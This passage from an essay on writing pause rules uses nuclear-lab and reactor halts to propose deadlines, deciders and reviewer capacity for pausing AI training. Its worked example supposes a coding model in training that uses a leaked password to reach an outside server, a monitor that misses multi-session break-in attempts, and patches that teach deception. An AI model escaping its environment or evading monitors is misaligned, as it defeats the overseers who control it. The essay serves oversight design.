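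Critics mainly object to the breadth of the ban. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Infectious disease experts made the same point in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). How much harm people see in a 15-month wait depends on whether they think the paused experiments could start a pandemic or help prevent one.

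### Los Alamos shuts everything in 2004

In July 2004, a laser partly blinded a student at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains US nuclear weapons. Two classified computer disks also seemed to be missing. On July 16, the director halted nearly all work there. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes what happened next in unusual detail.

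Within days, managers and federal officials sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk. Low-risk activities, such as office work, could restart after supervisors had met with each employee and an associate director had approved. Moderate-risk activities needed a self-assessment, a hearing before a board of senior managers and federal officials, and approval from the laboratory director and the federal site manager. The most hazardous activities also needed an independent review of their facilities. The Deputy Secretary of Energy had to approve any restart of work with classified disks.

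| Date | Low-risk activities approved (341 in all) | Moderate-risk (25) | High-risk (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2004 | 100% | Few or none | Few or none |
| October 25, 2004 | 100% | 83% | 21% |
| December 16, 2004 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| February 3, 2005 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| May 27, 2005 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nearly nine in ten activities resumed within 33 days, but the official shutdown lasted 315 days. The longer figure is a little misleading, because some of the last activities to receive approval were critical experiments that had continued throughout under special federal oversight. SecurityInfoWatch put the shutdown at seven months, until February 2005, when most of the hazardous work was running again.

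Under one of the exceptions for critical work, the laboratory could still ship nuclear fuel to France for a test. Officials believed that missing the shipment would have caused several years of delay and $1 billion in extra costs.

The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, while its federal overseer, the National Nuclear Security Administration, put the cost at up to $370 million. For example, if a unit spent $10,000 a day on staff and only its high-risk work, a tenth of the total, was still halted, the laboratory counted $1,000 a day, while the overseer counted the full $10,000 until the last activity resumed. The overseer also included far more of the laboratory's general running costs. GAO accepted neither figure because nobody had recorded how employees spent their time. Reconstructing the records from October onward would have taken about 16,000 hours.

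Investigators later found that the missing disks had never existed. One of the two incidents behind the shutdown was therefore a false alarm, but reviewers still found 430 safety and security concerns that staff had to fix before restarting, and another 3,047 that could wait until afterwards. Those findings make it hard to call the whole shutdown a mistake, though a series of smaller halts might have exposed the same problems for less money. The site manager had discussed that option with the laboratory before July, but they hadn't agreed on a plan.

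The shutdown also improved safety less than the number of repairs suggests. GAO found that staff broke the rules in at least three serious incidents after the shutdown began. In one, an employee inhaled acid fumes, went to the hospital, and did not tell managers for seven weeks.

### Twelve years at the plutonium facility

The second Los Alamos halt was narrower but lasted much longer. Plutonium can start a chain reaction if too much of it collects in one place. In June 2013, federal experts warned that the laboratory's plutonium facility no longer had enough staff who knew how to prevent this. Neile Miller, the acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, called the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended an immediate shutdown. McMillan had thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working, but he ordered the shutdown on June 27. The Center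 for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) reconstructed the call.

A week later, work with nuclear materials was on hold "until further notice," according to *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 5, 2013* by Davis and Verhaagen (2013), resident inspectors for the independent federal Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. McMillan told employees that a pause of less than a year would not significantly harm the laboratory's mission.

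Staff restarted work one procedure at a time. Operators checked that the written safety limits matched the real work, walked through the procedure to see whether people could follow it, and corrected it. Specialists in preventing chain reactions then reviewed the new version, and the director or a senior deputy released it. By November, staff had walked through about 300 procedures and identified changes to about 280 safety documents, according to a status report from the National Nuclear Security Administration (2013). The specialists couldn't keep up with the reviews, which generally limited how fast work could restart.

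When the pause began, the laboratory had only one qualified specialist, who was junior. A new engineer needs a year and a half of training to qualify and up to five years to become proficient, and few engineers want to move to Los Alamos. The laboratory borrowed staff from other sites and brought back retirees, but in early 2017 it still had only 10 of the 27 specialists it needed.

The requirements also grew. A 2013 letter from the Department of Energy promised an independent check for operations with large amounts of plutonium or with plutonium in liquids. In May 2014, the chair of the safety board complained that McMillan was trying to restart high-risk work without first setting written safety benchmarks. By September, every process still on hold needed a formal readiness assessment, and four needed one by federal reviewers (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2014). About two-thirds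 of the work had resumed by then under the director's simpler procedure. *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4 Work* (Jacobson, 2014) reported in July that the rest had no clear timetable.

The laboratory got four operations through the formal process in 2015 and scheduled four more for the next year, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2015). In 2016, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced that the facility was fully operating again, which implied that the pause had lasted about three years. But Exchange Monitor's *PF-4 in Full Operation at LANL* noted that 18 readiness activities were still to come over the next two years. The laboratory had finished what Verhaagen and Plaue (2016), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 30, 2016*, called the "revised scope" of the restart.

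The last big process to return was aqueous nitrate, which handles plutonium in liquid form. It was still shut in February 2024, when federal reviewers began to assess it (Gutowski, 2024, *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 23, 2024*). They found several problems the laboratory had to solve before restarting the process, including how to dispose of used resin, which can build up dangerous pressure in a closed container. The laboratory was still working on these problems in January 2025 (Freeman, Gutowski and Kemp, 2025, *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending January 10, 2025*). The process restarted that spring, almost twelve years after the pause began. Staff performed the last of its major steps for the first time in February 2026 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026, *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026*).

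An internal estimate in 2013 put the cost of idling the facility at more than $1 million a day in lost productivity. The total over twelve years was far lower than that rate would suggest, because much of the work resumed early. The facility also missed 29 planned tests of aging warhead cores, and in 2015 it couldn't support goals that Congress had set for disposing of nuclear material, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2015).

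McMillan's critics still have a good case that the restart was too quick. In May 2015, workers packed a waste drum with too much plutonium because the specialists had miscalculated the limit. Inspectors thought the year's problems were very similar to those behind the original pause. In the fall of 2017, reviewers found that the safety analysis for one process didn't show that every plausible accident would stop short of a chain reaction. Managers then paused all the facility's pyrochemistry, which uses high temperatures to process plutonium, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. If the laboratory had restarted everything within a year, as McMillan seems to have hoped, it might have been running that process on an unproven analysis.

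A pause at Los Alamos can last days rather than years. In February 2024, managers at a company that cleans up old waste there stopped a pipe-cutting job on a Tuesday after someone asked whether the safety analysis covered the workers' use of a spray bottle. Water can make a chain reaction more likely. Specialists judged the use of the spray bottle acceptable, and the job restarted on Thursday. The question was narrow, and people who could answer it were available.

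### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Japan had 54 nuclear reactors before an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Reactors at other plants shut down one after another for routine maintenance, and most didn't start again. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, took over in September 2012, and its safety standards came into force the following July. To restart their reactors, the power companies had to meet conditions that didn't exist when the reactors stopped.

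Officials at first expected each reactor review to take about six months, but the quickest took 14. The owner of Sendai 1, in southern Japan, applied in July 2013 and received approval in September 2014, but the reactor didn't restart until August 2015. The owner of Tomari 3, in the north, applied on the same day and waited until July 2025 for approval. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had restarted, and a fifteenth, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, followed in January 2026.

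Much of the dispute was about geology. Japan doesn't allow critical parts of a reactor to stand above an active fault, and a company may have to drill and dig for years to show that a fault is inactive. In November 2024, the regulator refused an application for the first time under the new standards, because it couldn't rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor. The owner had applied nine years earlier and had caused part of the delay by rewriting drilling records that the reviewers relied on.

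A regulator's approval doesn't always lead to a restart. Operators normally seek the consent of local governments too, and courts have sometimes ordered a reactor to stop. The regulator approved design changes at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2017, then barred the plant from operating between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures.

Japan also shows how a deadline can favor caution. Reactor owners had five years to build a backup control center in case of a terrorist attack. Sendai 1's owner didn't finish in time and had to shut the reactor down in March 2020, although it was otherwise allowed to run. The reactor restarted that November, once the center was ready. The owner had a strong reason to finish because its reactor had to stay shut until it did.

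The long reviews forced Japan to burn more imported gas and coal, which is expensive and pollutes the air. But two years after Fukushima, the regulator could hardly have ignored a possible fault under a reactor. A six-month limit on approving or refusing Tsuruga 2 would probably have led to the same refusal much sooner, and the company could then have decided whether to collect better evidence or give up.

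### The mechanisms that prolong a halt

| Mechanism | Clearest example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No named decider | Flu moratorium, 2012 | The researchers waited for many governments, then decided for themselves |
| Conditions written after the stop | US funding pause, 2014 | No project without an exemption could restart until three bodies had finished a policy |
| A deadline with no penalty | US order, 2025 | The policy came 329 days late and the suspension continued |
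| Too few reviewers | Los Alamos plutonium facility | Finished work waited for a handful of specialists |
| New requirements during the halt | Los Alamos plutonium facility | Processes still on hold in 2014 needed formal readiness assessments |
| Real unsolved hazards | Tsuruga 2 | Nobody could rule out an active fault |

Outsiders can easily mistake one of these for another, because a team waiting for a reviewer looks much like a team waiting for a discovery. The reviewers may not see the difference either. Suppose a laboratory has 300 procedures to clear and its specialists can review two a week. Each review takes only days, but the last procedure waits almost three years. With ten reviews a week, the wait falls to 30 weeks. Extra staff would shorten this queue without making any review less careful, but they wouldn't resolve a halt like the one at Tsuruga, where the problem is the safety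 of the ground under the site.

The plutonium facility had at least three of these problems at once, which is why its managers' early estimate was so far off. They needed more specialists, the reviews were stricter than they had planned for, and the reviews kept finding real faults. Fixing the staff shortage alone would have helped, but probably not enough to finish within a year.

AI companies face some of the same bottlenecks. More reviewers might shorten the wait for Anthropic's remaining high-risk RL environments. OpenAI wrote its stricter requirements for Critical models much faster than the US government produced a policy on viruses, partly because nobody outside the company had to agree to them.

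## How can a pause rule be written so that the decision comes on time?

A workable pause rule names one person to make the decision by a set date. If that person misses the date, the work stays paused and the case goes to someone more senior. The company also needs enough reviewers to read each case in time. Several proposals contain parts of such a rule, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on a real AI pause, so much of the drafting depends on judgment.

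### Halting at once or asking first

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any technical employee can halt a training run but must soon justify the halt in writing and get approval from someone more senior to extend it. The approval requirement is partly a defense against sabotage, since an employee who wanted the project to fail could keep stopping runs by claiming to see a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore considers an alternative in which staff can only request a pause. The compliance or risk monitoring team would have to review the request within a short period, and the run would continue in the meantime.

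Whether a request is enough depends on how quickly a model could do irreversible harm. Some researchers think an AI might improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but not thoroughly refuted, and concludes that the most cautious policy is to let everyone halt a run immediately.

The costs also favor an immediate halt. Suppose one alarm in twenty is real, each takes an hour to check, and a stopped run costs $2 million a day. Stopping for every alarm wastes 19 hours per real danger, or about $1.6 million. Making staff request a halt avoids that cost but lets the real danger continue for another hour. Immediate halts are cheaper if that hour would do more than $1.6 million of harm on average, which is quite likely for a model that is breaking into other computers. A saboteur could raise many more false alarms, but managers would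 soon see the pattern in the written justifications and could deal with that person without taking away everyone else's power to halt a run.

Requiring senior approval to extend a pause beyond an hour limits sabotage, but it could also end a justified pause because an executive was asleep. It would be safer to require the executive to review the case by a deadline and keep the run paused until then.

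### Proposals for ending a pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities pauses work on that model and similar ones, and other developers pause similar work too. The first developer then contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may require harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

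Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme has four versions, which differ in who decides on the restart: each developer alone, the developers together, a shared auditor, or a regulator. They find the auditor version particularly promising and think the law should eventually require pauses. Their scheme sets no deadline for the restart decision, although a late decision would hold up several companies at once. They also worry that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors, and concede that there is no empirical evidence yet for the scheme's benefits.

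*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how to end a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI. The cap would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time it took to build the fastest-built frontier data center so far.

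A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but Finke considers it a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect the limits to end can spend the last months preparing to expand, and anyone who wants to influence the decision knows when to lobby. Safety progress is a better guide, but countries will find it harder to agree on whether it has happened. Finke's plan uses the date to force a decision and leaves the conditions to be set later by people who will know more.

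Finke writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years," so the cap apparently lapses if the countries agree on neither conditions nor an extension. A country that wanted to end the cap could therefore just reject every proposal. A company's pause has the same weakness if it expires while executives are still arguing.

Five years would be far too long for one training run, but a company can follow the same order. It can stop the work first, give someone a deadline for proposing the conditions for resuming, and then decide.

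Perez recommends a different default for government emergency orders. Each order would give reasons, name the conditions for resuming and who may certify them, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary. Automatic expiry suits a government, which should have to keep justifying its power over a private company and can issue a new order if the danger remains. It is riskier for a company's own pause, because the people responsible for renewing the pause may want the work to resume and let it lapse.

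The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down after certain incidents. As Perez describes it, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, with review by a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force during this process. These deadlines apply only if the company appeals. The bill sets no expiry date or conditions for resuming, so an order that nobody appealed could last indefinitely.

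### A draft rule

The table gives one possible pause rule for a company, with the basis for each choice. "Research" means that studies of many decisions support the choice, "cases" means that a few documented halts support it, and "judgment" means that it rests on reasoning alone. The research comes from other fields, so even that support is indirect.

| Choice | Suggested rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
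| Deadlines | Hour 1, day 1, day 7 and day 30 for a severe danger; a final decision by day 7 for a minor fault | Research that deadlines change when people decide; judgment on the lengths |
| Default | Work stays stopped and the case goes to someone more senior | Judgment |
| Extensions | Each needs a new finding, a new date and a more senior signature | Judgment |
| Decider | One named person, with a named deputy | Cases |
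| Reviewers | People outside the project's chain of command | Judgment |
| Partial resumption | Safe parts restart early; the rest keeps its own date | Cases |
| Resumption conditions | In writing by day 7; later changes need a reason and a senior signature | Cases |
| Cancellation | Automatic at day 90 if nobody has made the day-30 decision | Judgment |
| Publication | A short summary of each pause and the age of every open one | Judgment |
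| Review capacity | A maximum number of open cases per reviewer | Research and arithmetic |

### How long to allow

A severe danger calls for a faster first response than a minor fault, but a slower restart. If a model has reached an outside server, the company should contain it within minutes, and may then need weeks to find out how it got there. A broken scoring program can wait until the next morning and may take only a few days to repair. A single deadline for both cases would either rush the investigation of the model or delay the restart after the repair.

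A team that wants its model back might rate a severe problem as minor, and a nervous reviewer might rate every problem as severe. The first rating may also be an honest mistake, as Anthropic's was for its summer incidents. The reviewer should therefore be able to raise the severity level at any time, but lowering it should require the decider's signature.

Giving every reviewer 30 days may delay decisions that could be made sooner. In the drug studies, FDA approvals bunched up just before the deadline, which suggests that many reviewers won't finish early even though they're allowed to.

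*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a reason not to set a date for the restart itself. In its mathematical model, the hazard shrinks exponentially during a pause as researchers add protection. If they halved it every six months, for example, they would need 18 months to reduce it to an eighth. The paper calculates that even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of research to keep the later hazard under the chosen ceiling, and only 12 months were available. The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. But if the research would take anything like three years, a promise to restart after 60 days would be reckless. A 30-day deadline for a decision is still reasonable, because the decider can refuse to restart the project.

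### Missed deadlines and extensions

Keeping work stopped by default removes much of the pressure to decide, as it did when the US government was late with its new policy on virus research. The rule should therefore penalize the decider for being late, whatever they end up deciding. For example, the company could bar the decider from approving any new training run while a decision is overdue.

A limit of, say, two extensions would stop executives from renewing a pause out of habit. But with no extensions left, they might restart work that was still dangerous. It seems better to allow any number of extensions and make each one harder to get than the last. The first could need the head of safety's signature, the second the chief executive's and the third the board's. Each extension would also require a written record of something learned since the last decision. If nobody has learned anything,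 the company should either pay for research that could settle the question or cancel the work.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that only an independent body be able to extend an emergency stop ordered by a company's outside supervisor. This protects the company from a supervisor who would prolong the stop indefinitely. If the same rule applied to a pause the company ordered itself, a justified pause could end because the independent body was slow to decide, unless work stayed stopped until it did.

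### Who decides and who reviews

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own every important decision, so that responsibility doesn't disappear into a committee. The flu researchers' pause dragged on partly for lack of such a person. A name is not enough by itself, however, since the late virus policy also had a named official. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting such records.)

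Someone who expects personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge the decision-maker on the process, by whether the record stated the evidence and the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. This helps, but someone can keep a careful record and still make a timid or reckless decision.

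For the most dangerous work, the company may want several people to agree to a restart. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of the board before a model entered each new stage of development, so a split board would hold the model back. That rule suits a restart that could do irreversible harm, but it would be far too slow for a pause caused by a broken scoring program.

The reviewers should not report to the manager whose project is paused. Rosenbacke and colleagues test independence by asking who can dismiss the reviewers and who pays them. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software that could endanger astronauts. But independent reviewers still rely on the project team to explain the system, and few people have the skills to review it. Requiring outsiders for every fault could create the kind of queue that delayed the Los Alamos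 plutonium facility. A sensible compromise is to use staff from another division for minor faults and to require an outside reviewer before a project can restart after a severe one.

The person who raised the alarm may also need help. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical dissent, ideally with members from outside that employee's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a surrogate present the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. In a pause review, the surrogate could also argue for keeping the run stopped while the run's managers argue for restarting it.

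### Fixing the conditions early

A company that writes its resumption conditions after seeing the test results can set the pass mark to match them. Medical researchers avoid this by registering in advance what will count as success, and Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the same for reviews of AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also calls for companies to decide in advance what triggers a pause and how the pause will work. It gave one company 25% on this point because the company's framework said only that it would "pause development when necessary."

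Nobody can write good conditions in the first hour, though, because nobody knows the cause yet. A condition about passwords is useless if the model got in another way. Day 7 is a guess at when reviewers will know enough. After that, they should still be able to add a condition for a newly discovered danger, but they should explain why and not raise the standard merely because the pause gave them time to think of improvements.

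At least one test should be new to the team that repaired the model. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch bad behavior can reinforce it, for example by teaching a model to deceive. The model might then pass the test it failed before but still misbehave elsewhere.

Partial resumption carries a similar risk. Alaga and Schuett point out that developers may keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then apply all the improvements at once when the limit ends. The large model could then become much more capable than the one the reviewers examined. If the team has changed its methods since the halt, the reviewers should test the model again before the full run restarts.

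### Cancellation and publication

Automatic cancellation at day 90 would free the people and computers assigned to a forgotten project. But an executive could then end a project by ignoring it, so its manager should be able to demand a board vote before day 90, and to propose the work again later as a new project. The reviewers should also file what they learned, since the next model may have the same fault. A project with a current, properly recorded extension would not be cancelled, however old it was.

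Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a summary of each major decision: that a record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and what happened. Outside supervisors would keep the evidence and the challengers' names. The company could withhold other details for a stated reason and period. This would let outsiders see that a decision was late without revealing an unrepaired weakness to hackers.

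Publication could also make companies less willing to pause. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to resist publishing test results because the effect on their reputations is unpredictable. Delaying the summary until the company has contained the danger would help a little. Publishing how long each open pause has lasted would be less sensitive and probably more useful.

### One halt from the first hour to day 30

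At 10 a.m. on Monday, March 1, an engineer notices that a coding model in training has found a password in an old log and used it to enter a server outside its test environment. The engineer stops all 40 RL environments in the run.

| Deadline | What the record contains | If nobody signs in time |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1, March 1 | The engineer describes what the model did, what has stopped and where the logs are; the duty officer confirms that the alarm is real | The run stays off and the head of safety takes over at once |
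| Day 1, March 2 | The head of safety classes the danger as severe, names an outside reviewer, allows small tests in a sealed system and sets March 31 for the decision | The run stays off and the chief executive has until March 3 |
| Day 7, March 8 | The reviewer traces the fault to six environments; the head of safety restarts the other 34 and sets three conditions for the six | All 40 stay off and the chief executive has until March 10 |
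| Day 30, March 31 | The head of safety cancels two of the six and keeps four stopped until April 14 | The six stay off; the chief executive has until April 3, then the board until April 10 |

The three conditions are that engineers remove every stored password, that people who did not build the repair try to break out and fail, and that a new monitor catches at least 58 of 60 planted break-in attempts. By March 31 the team has met the first two, but the monitor has caught only 55. Two of the environments are no longer worth repairing, so the head of safety cancels them. For the others, the entry reads: "Stopped until April 14. The monitor misses attempts spread over several sessions. The team will correct this and test again by April 12."

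If the standard had not been in writing since March 8, someone would probably have argued that 55 was close enough. Someone may still want to repeat the test in the hope of a better score. A monitor that catches 95% of attempts has about a 42% chance of passing on one try and a 66% chance of passing at least once in two tries, so the reviewer should refuse to repeat the test until the team has changed the monitor.

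Restarting 34 of the 40 environments on day 7 prevents most of the lost work. By March 31 the project has lost 418 environment-days (40 environments for seven days, then six for 23), compared with 1,200 if all 40 had stayed off.

Suppose the head of safety signs nothing on March 31. The six environments stay off and the case goes to the chief executive, who is traveling and misses the April 3 deadline. The board misses its April 10 deadline. By then the head of safety cannot approve new runs, so other teams have begun to complain, and the overdue case appears in the company's published list. If nobody acts by May 30, day 90, the company cancels the work on all six environments. These consequences don't guarantee a good decision, but they give people outside the project reasons to ask for one.

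### Enough reviewers to meet the deadline

Suppose a company has 20 halts a month and each lasts nine days on average. The number open at any time follows from Little's law, which Little and Graves, in *Little's Law*, explain for managers. The average number of items in a system, L, equals the average rate at which they arrive, λ, multiplied by the average time each one stays, W:

L = λ × W

Nine days is 0.3 of a month, so L is 20 × 0.3, or 6 open cases. A manager who sees six open cases might think the reviewers have little to do, but they have to close one nearly every working day.

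*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* first proves the law for a supermarket that is empty when it opens and when it closes, so every customer who enters also leaves. Reviewers similarly need to finish cases as fast as they arrive. If 20 cases arrive each month and the reviewers can finish only 15, the backlog grows by five a month, and a new case has to wait for all the earlier ones.

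| Months since the backlog began | Cases waiting | Wait before a new case is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | About 10 days |
| 3 | 15 | About 1 month |
| 6 | 30 | About 2 months |
| 12 | 60 | About 4 months |

After three months, every new case will miss a 30-day deadline if the reviewers take cases in order. They should usually take severe cases first, but then minor ones wait longer. If five of the 20 new cases each month are severe, only ten reviews a month are left for the other 15. After six months, a new minor case waits three months instead of two, and minor experiments end up forgotten as a result.

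Hiring enough people to finish 20 cases a month stops the backlog from growing but doesn't clear it. To clear 30 old cases in three months, the team has to finish 30 a month, twice its original capacity.

Even with no backlog, a capacity of 20 cases a month is too low, because halts arrive in clusters and some reviews take much longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). When 20 cases arrive a month, the average case takes a month if the team can finish 21 and six days if it can finish 25. A nine-day average requires a capacity of about 23, so the team must have some spare time in an ordinary week, as team leaders on Toyota's assembly lines do.

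*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, adjusted for risk. When a reviewer's load exceeds that maximum, the organization must add reviewers, slow the work or pause low-priority AI agents. The advice concerns people who approve the actions of AI agents, but a company could apply it to halted projects by starting no new runs until the reviewers catch up. The executives who want new runs can also pay for more reviewers, and this rule would give them a reason to do so.

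Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about whole generations of models. They use the term "review debt" for what happens when a company starts training or releasing a new model before it has properly assessed the problems in the last one. They propose that each company publish how long a model took to build and how long it took to check, along with a rule for which checks must be complete before the next step. A widening gap between the two times would suggest that the reviewers are falling behind, though the times don't measure safety, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

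### Meeting the deadline without looking

A company can report that it met every review deadline even when its reviewers have too little time to review every case properly. Suppose 20 cases are due in a month and a proper review takes ten hours, but the reviewers have only 150 hours. To close every case on time, they can cut each review to seven and a half hours, or review 15 cases properly and sign off on the other five without reading them.

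The best evidence that people do this comes from patents. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual US patent examiners through promotions that reduced the time they had for each application. After promotion, they scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), the data covered 1.4 million applications, and examiners at a senior grade had a 29% higher grant rate than those at a junior one. The researchers estimated that doubling the time for every application would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Because they followed the same examiners over time, the increase can't be explained simply by generous examiners getting promoted, though promotion may change more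 than an examiner's schedule.

Patent examiners are supposed to grant an application unless they find a reason to refuse it, so running out of time favors approval. Under a rule that keeps AI work stopped by default, a hurried reviewer may find it easier to extend every pause without reading the file. The work would then stay stopped indefinitely, even though the reviewer signed each monthly extension on time. An extension should therefore require a finding, just as a restart does.

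Software users take the same shortcut. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which AI agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent do anything without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the requests didn't make clear what the agent was about to do. Incident reports can't show how common this is, but they suggest that reviewers need short, informative files as well as time.

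*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, review becomes nominal when reviewers persistently get more work than they can handle. One condition is that other people can add work with little effort while the reviewers or their organization take the blame for mistakes. An AI company can easily get into this position, as Anthropic did with its RL environments in the spring.

A company can check whether reviewers approve files without reading them by recording how long they spend on each file and by planting some restart requests with obvious faults, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests for agent approvals. If reviewers sign a quarter of their cases unread, they have only about a 6% chance of catching all of ten planted faults. Someone outside the team must make sure that a planted request can't restart anything. A team that can review only 15 files a month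 would need two-thirds of a month for ten planted requests, so the company should spread them over the year and count them in the reviewers' workload.
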